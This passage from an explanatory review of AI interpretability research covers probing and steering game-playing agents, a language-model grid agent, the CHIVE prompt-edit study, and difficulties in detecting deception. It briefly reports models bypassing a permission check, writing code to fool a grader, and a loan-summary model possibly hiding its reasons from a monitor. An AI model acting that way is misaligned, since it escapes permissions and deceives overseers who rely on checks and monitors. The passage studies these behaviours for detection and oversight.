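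The team also read the agent's plan after the edits, and in their examples it followed the long route. The probe was almost certain to report a change at the edited squares, because the team had added the probe's own directions there. The rest of the long route is more informative because the team had edited only its first square. The network seems to have planned the remaining steps itself, starting from the inserted arrow.

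A further experiment makes it harder to attribute the results to disruption, because the edit made the agent more competent. The team built 200 levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. If the agent pushes the box onto that target straight away, it blocks the corridor and can't reach another box at the far end. The unedited agent makes this mistake and solves none of the levels unless it has extra time to plan first, in which case it solves most of them. Adding an arrow that means "the agent will step into the corridor" often led it to solve the level without the extra time.

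### Changing the plan without changing the goal

In all the successful Sokoban edits, the agent still put every box on a target, so the goal "get the boxes onto the targets" predicted the final result with and without the edit. The edits changed how the agent pursued that goal. They are therefore strong evidence for a description of its plan, but not evidence about where the network stores its goal, if it stores one in any particular place.

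Retargeting this agent would mean making it push a box to a square that isn't a target and leave it there. A tester could try copying the activations from a target square to an empty one. But if the agent then pushed a box to the empty square, it might just have mistaken that square for a target, as the maze-solving mouse may have done when an edited activation marked a false cheese location.

The Sokoban agent may have no activation that records its goal. It was rewarded for the same thing in every training level, so the network never had to track which goal applied. Its weights could turn any picture of boxes and targets into a plan for bringing them together. The plan has to be different in every level, so it is more likely than the goal to be represented in the activations. *Searching for Goals* notes that the environment makes retargeting infeasible in Sokoban.

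The comparison with Craftax is therefore limited. In Sokoban, the probes read the agent's intended path, and editing that path steered the agent. In Craftax, they were meant to read which achievement or item would come next. That is closer to a goal than a path is, but it is often obvious from the agent's surroundings. The agents also had different kinds of network, so no single difference explains why the edits worked in Sokoban but not in Craftax.

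### What a failed edit shows

The failed steering in Craftax shows only that adding these directions the way Bush tried does not redirect the agent. Several explanations for the failure remain possible, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Why it could apply to the Craftax agent | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no goal state and reacts to its surroundings. | The observation predicts the next step as well as the activations do. | Create situations where the usual reaction doesn't help with any remaining achievement. |
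| The goal is in the weights. | The rules for earning reward were the same in every episode. | Reverse a weight transplant and see whether the agent does less of that activity. |
| The activations encode the goal non-linearly. | Bush used linear probes. | Compare a more flexible probe with an equally flexible one on the observation. |
| The goal is spread over many reflexes. | Different rewards had largely independent sets of weights. | Edit several sets together. |
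| The edit was poor. | A wrong layer or strength could have hidden an effect. | Vary both, and try the method on an agent with a known goal state. |

A non-linear encoding is the hardest of these to establish, because even an untrained network can pass a swap test if the map is flexible enough.

The Sokoban results show that a poor edit could easily be to blame when steering fails. Success rates fell when the edit strength α was too small or too large. A small edit doesn't change the plan enough, and a large one probably pushes the activations outside their normal range. Adding arrows to more squares of the long route raised success at low strengths but lowered it at high ones. Success also fell, especially for the agent's own route, when the team left out the "never" edits on the short route.

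The results also depended on the layer. In the corridor levels, the arrow for the agent's path worked very well in layer 2, where an arrow for moving the box out of the way did no better than a random direction. In layer 3, the box arrow was much more successful than the agent arrow. Probes could read both concepts in all three layers, so someone who tested the box arrow only in layer 2 could have wrongly concluded that the agent doesn't use its box plan in these levels.

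It would be useful to test the Craftax method on an agent with a known goal state. Someone could train a similar agent that sees an instruction, such as "collect coal" or "collect iron", only at the start of each episode. The agent would have to keep the instruction in its activations or in its memory of past observations. If Bush's probes and steering vectors could find and change the instruction in that agent, their failure on the original agent would be much stronger evidence that it has no goal state.

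A description of the agent's goal may still meet the prediction criterion when every edit fails. In Craftax, the baseline probes accurately predicted the agent's next achievement without using its activations. A description such as "it completes whichever achievement its inventory and surroundings make easiest" might predict it equally well.

That accuracy comes from ordinary games, in which doing the obvious thing usually leads to an achievement. To test the description elsewhere, a tester could put the agent next to a tree when it has plenty of wood and has already completed every achievement that wood makes possible, with iron it needs slightly farther away in the other direction. The description predicts that the agent will go for the iron, whereas a reflex for gathering nearby materials would make it chop down the tree.

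## Language models: predicting from transcripts, activations and decoded beliefs

The Craftax and Sokoban agents learned their goals from rewards, so people had to infer what those goals were. A language model can receive a goal in its prompt, which makes the goal easier to name. But predictions based on that goal can still be wrong if the model misreads its situation or pursues something nobody told it to.

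### An agent told to reach G

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes tests in which GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, steers an agent through a grid. The prompt shows the whole grid as text, with symbols for the walls, the agent and a goal square marked G, and includes an instruction to reach G in as few steps as possible. The model writes its reasoning, names one move, and then gets the updated grid.

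To test the description "take the shortest path to G", the team compared each of the agent's moves with the best available ones, which a standard search algorithm worked out from the real grid. They made 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with anything from no inner walls to a full maze, and ran the agent ten times on each. The agent chose a best move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. It made no mistakes in grids without inner walls, but got only 66.6% of its moves right in full mazes, where guessing would get 25% right because only one of the four moves is best.

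The team then mirrored, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. All four changes keep the difficulty the same, and none significantly affected the agent's performance. This result counts against any description tied to a direction or a corner, such as the one that fitted Langosco and colleagues' mouse.

The team had also tried grids in which the agent could see only the area it had explored. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and known dead ends, and even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, backtracked for no reason. The team set these grids aside because they couldn't separate a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) presents a method meant to separate the two by inferring a model's abilities from subtasks.

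### A key that opens nothing

In some grids, the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to G, and it succeeded every time. The team then removed the door and left the key. The agent still reached G in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The effect is small, since only about 3% of its moves were mistakes.

Another grid had two equally short paths to G, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The team also ran the grid without the key and found that the agent's routes differed, but they didn't report how often it took the path where the key had been, so it's hard to say how strongly the key attracted it.

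The team suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt could also be responsible, because it explains that keys unlock doors and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before opening one. A tester could remove that explanation, or replace the key with a symbol that has no such associations. If the agent still made detours for the key without the explanation, the training data would be the more likely cause.

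### Reading the agent's map

To find out how the model represents the grid, the team trained probes to label each square as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding (which fills out smaller grids). The main probes read activations from a middle layer at the end of the prompt, before the model starts reasoning. Non-linear probes labelled about 70% of squares correctly. On 11-by-11 grids, they labelled 75.7% correctly, compared with 39.1% for linear probes.

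The decoded maps are rough. The probes usually marked several squares around the agent and several around the goal. The most probable square for each was on average less than two steps from the right one, even in the largest grids. The probes were worse at finding walls. Because flexible probes can compute part of the map themselves rather than read it from the activations, an untrained copy of the model would be a useful control.

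The probes' accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model finished reasoning. The team suggest that the model's activations shift from representing the layout of the grid towards representing the next move.

They also trained probes to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that a probe couldn't build later predictions on earlier ones. The best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterward, though someone who read that reasoning could probably name the next move without a probe. Before the reasoning, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do that 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline. An agent often walks in a straight line, so guessing the same direction five times would probably do better.

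### When the goal is right and the belief is wrong

Suppose an agent wants to reach G, which is on square 11 of a corridor, but believes that G is on square 9. It starts on square 1 and moves right eight times, as "reach G" predicts, but then hovers around square 9. A tester who counted only arrivals at G would score the correct description zero.

An agent that wants to reach G but believes it is two squares to the left of its true position would make the same moves as an agent that sees G correctly and wants to be two squares to the left of it. The tester therefore needs separate evidence of where the agent believes G is, such as a probe's output or the agent's answer when asked.

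At each step, the grid-world team worked out the best moves on the map decoded by their probes and checked whether the agent had made one of them. The table shows the results by how much of the grid was walled, from 0 for no inner walls to 1 for a full maze.

| Wall density | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
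|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average across grid sizes, 57.9% of the agent's mistakes were the best moves on the decoded map. The team conclude that a substantial share of its failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

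That may be right, but the decoded map didn't improve predictions overall. It matched 82.5% of the agent's moves on average, against about 87% for the real grid. In the largest grids, about 21 of every 100 moves were mistakes, and 13 of those fitted the decoded map. But about 13 other moves were right on the real grid and wrong on the decoded map, so the decoded map predicted moves there only about as well as the real grid. In grids without inner walls, the agent never made a mistake, although 5.4% of its moves were wrong according to the decoded map. It evidently had better information there than the probes recovered.

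The team think the decoded map did worse because they had reduced each blurred area to a single square. When they allowed for several likely positions of the agent and the goal, the decoded maps matched more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as correct, whatever the agent believes. A fairer comparison would blur the real grid at random by the same amount. If the random blur fitted as many of the mistakes, the decoded map would be poor evidence of what the agent believed.

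A misplaced goal doesn't explain the mistakes well either. Misplacing the goal by a square or two should matter mostly near G, but the agent was less accurate when it was far away. Missing walls could explain that, but the decoded map accounts for the smallest share of mistakes in full mazes, where walls matter most. The agent may have made many of those mistakes because it planned poorly, even with the right goal and an adequate map.

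### Swapping states between two grids

The team read the decoded maps and plans but didn't edit a map to move the goal and see whether the agent followed. They did run preliminary interchange interventions, which come closer to testing a cause.

For these experiments, the researchers used pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They chose pairs with no best move in common and checked that the model picked a best move on each grid. They then copied activations from one run into the other at one of four places: the whole text of the grid, only the squares that differed, the end of the prompt, or the end of the reasoning.

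| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer at a time (layer 7, 15 or 23) | the move changed in 0 of 456 runs |
| All layers at once | the move changed |
| Control pairs, where the best move should stay the same | the move stayed the same in 144 of 144 runs |

Swapping activations in all layers worked only at the text of the grid or immediately before the model named its move. Neither result is much evidence of where the network stores anything, because the first swap is much like showing the model a different grid and the second is much like pasting in the other run's answer.

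The single-layer failures are also hard to interpret, because the other layers still encode the original grid. By the end of the reasoning, the model has usually chosen a move and may have written it down. The team conclude that the relevant information is spread over several layers, so probes can read it but narrow edits can't easily change it.

"Take the shortest path to G" therefore meets the prediction criterion well in small or open grids and less well in mazes. The intervention criterion remains untested for this agent's goal. Even a successful single-layer swap would have shown only where the model represents the agent or the goal square. It would have faced the same objection as the cheese channels in the maze-solving mouse, that the intervention may change a belief rather than a goal.

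### Editing the target and leaving the map alone

The cheese-and-star experiment proposed for a new mouse would separate belief from goal, and it is convenient to run on a language model because a tester can change the model's goal through the prompt. Suppose a grid contains two squares, G and K, in opposite directions from the agent. One prompt tells the model to reach G and the other tells it to reach K. The grid is the same in both, so any difference in the activations for the grid or the answer must come from the instruction.

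The tester copies activations from the K run into the G run, in a few layers and only at points after the instruction. Replacing the instruction's own activations in every layer would amount to rewriting the prompt. If the agent then heads for K and still reports the right positions for both squares, the edit has changed its target but not its representation of where the squares are. Copying activations between two differently worded instructions to reach G should not change its route.

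The tester should check for side effects too. The edited agent should navigate to K about as well as an agent told to go there. If it heads for K but starts walking into walls, the edit hasn't retargeted it. The agent should still answer unrelated questions normally and follow a later instruction to go somewhere else.

### Explanations that predict the effect of a prompt edit

Anyone predicting the grid-world agent's next move could already see the grid, so its probes needed to be compared with a baseline like the raw observation in Craftax. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared internal evidence with such a baseline for thousands of behaviours. The work came from the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

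*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging a model's explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which applies the prediction criterion to one answer at a time. A good explanation of an answer should help people predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people will expect it to say that penguins can fly.

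Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds odd behaviours and looks for their causes in four steps:

1. *Sample.* The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. *Screen.* Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
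3. *Investigate.* An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects a new set of answers and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour has changed.
4. *Verify.* A separate judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function that multiplies a random fraction by a number called "max", rounds down, and adds a number called "min". With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigating agent renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, which showed that the misleading names had caused the error.

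Karvonen and colleagues use the experiments to build a set of claims with known answers. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they count a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and false only if it was at most 15. The false claims aren't easy to spot, because the investigating agent had thought those edits worth trying. After filtering out vague, confounded and unreproducible cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

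### Three tools that didn't improve the predictions

A predictor, itself a language model, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In some runs, it can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the studied model's activations:

- An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about activations in ordinary language.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of an activation state.
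- A *sparse autoencoder*, the kind of tool used on the Heist agent, lists the active features, here with a short label for each.

The scores in the table are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
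|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result when the studied model was Qwen3-8B, and with a reasoning model. They varied the number of tool calls and how much of the transcript the tools covered, and the score never moved by more than 0.012. They also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, and it found none that helped.

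The predictors did use the tools. Gemma once recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions didn't indicate that Gemma distinguished between models that can and can't generate text, so the predictor lowered the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.25. This was the right direction, because the edit didn't change Gemma's recommendation.

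In another case, the autoencoder's output was relevant but misleading. A user asked about the goals that streamers set on the platform Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The user hadn't mentioned xqc, but the name was in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool. When the investigating agent changed that default, Gemma stopped choosing xqc. The predictor had rated it unlikely that Gemma copied the name from the prompt, because the autoencoder described Gemma as coming up with famous streamers, and xqc is one.

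Karvonen and colleagues explain the overall result similarly. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a causal link between them. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit causal link for only three (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but the predictor could already get most of that information from the transcript.

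The tools also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one.

### Explanations from the model itself

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a model's own explanations can help a second model predict the first model's answers to related questions. This is compatible with the CHIVE result, because a written explanation can state a reason outright, which the descriptions of activations rarely did.

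Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of prompt edits but misled stronger models, because the explanations were often confident, specific and wrong.

Training models to give yes-or-no predictions worked better. After training on CHIVE's experiments, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B predicted how edits would affect their own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcripts. They also got better at predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their answer, a type of question that wasn't in their training data.

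A model could make these predictions about its own behaviour by learning general patterns, without accessing a goal or any other internal state. When the team trained Qwen3-8B and a similar-sized Llama model on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour just as well.

### What CHIVE doesn't test

The three tools only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering vectors and activation swaps because a predictor that could edit the model would come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The study therefore doesn't show whether such edits can support a causal claim or redirect a model.

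It is also weak evidence about goals. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story, and each explanation concerned a feature of a single prompt, whereas a goal description has to predict behaviour across many situations. A tool could fail to show why Gemma misread one function and still detect a goal that affects thousands of conversations.

The tools did prove useful in some earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word, and an investigator tried to discover it. The quirk often stands out because it appears in the activations as a concept that the prompt never mentions. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually something in the prompt, and the tools have to distinguish it from the rest of the prompt.

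In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues still argue that the tools are valuable because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may involve clearer internal representations than a coding mistake does. A tool that detects signs of concealment can also be useful even if nobody knows whether those signs caused anything.

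But Karvonen and colleagues warn that claims about what a model believed often imply a causal claim. Their example is a statement in a system card, a developer's published report on a model's testing, that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it thought the bypass illegitimate. They recommend checking such claims by editing the prompt or the activations, although they admit that changing only the suspected cause is often hard. Until the tools do better on tests like theirs, they would treat causal claims based on those tools as "suggestive evidence".

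Some researchers would reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for other experiments to check. Karvonen and colleagues tested this use on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five guesses at the cause. For each behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases are too few to establish whether the tools help researchers find hypotheses, but their suggestions should also be compared with what people or models could have guessed without them.

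### Why a language model's goals are harder to attribute than an animal's

Prompt edits can also help researchers decide whether a model has a goal at all. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss this for deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label, because labelling one requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

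Animal researchers face a version of this problem. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then play in the garden once its owner lets it out. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, a learned habit is the more likely explanation.

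Smith and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in a language model that another team had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might be hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it might have a reflex to write harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow.

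A tester could tell the model that there is no monitor. If the model had been hiding nationality from the monitor, it might start to mention it openly, whereas a model acting by reflex should write the same summaries as before. But unchanged summaries could also mean that the model didn't believe the message, so the tester would need to check what the model believed after reading it.

Smith and colleagues argue that beliefs and intentions are harder to attribute to language models than to animals, especially in short conversations. One complication is role-play. A model that lies within a story set up by its prompt may be trying to deceive someone, or it may be following an instruction to play a liar. Another is that a prompt can change what the model seems to believe, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may be sincere both times. They think claims about a current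 model's beliefs and goals are difficult to establish at best, and that in some cases there may be no determinate answer.

A description of a language model's goal may therefore need to specify the prompt. "It wants to go into the garden" may predict a dog's behaviour for years, but "it wants to reach G" holds for the grid-world model only under a prompt that sets that task. A broader description, such as "it does what the prompt asks", would cover other tasks but would not predict the model's detours for useless keys. If a prompt casts the model as a treasure hunter and it then collects every key, a tester would have to decide whether the goal belongs to the model or to the character. The answer may not matter for predicting what the model does under that prompt, but it matters for predicting what the model will do once the story ends.

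Language models are easier to experiment on than dogs in other respects, because a researcher can return a model to exactly the same starting point, change one sentence and collect 30 new answers. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment, using closely related prompts that vary what the model has reason to believe. However, changing one sentence can have several effects at once. Telling the loan model that there is no monitor may change its belief about the monitor, but it may also suggest that the conversation is a test or part of a story.
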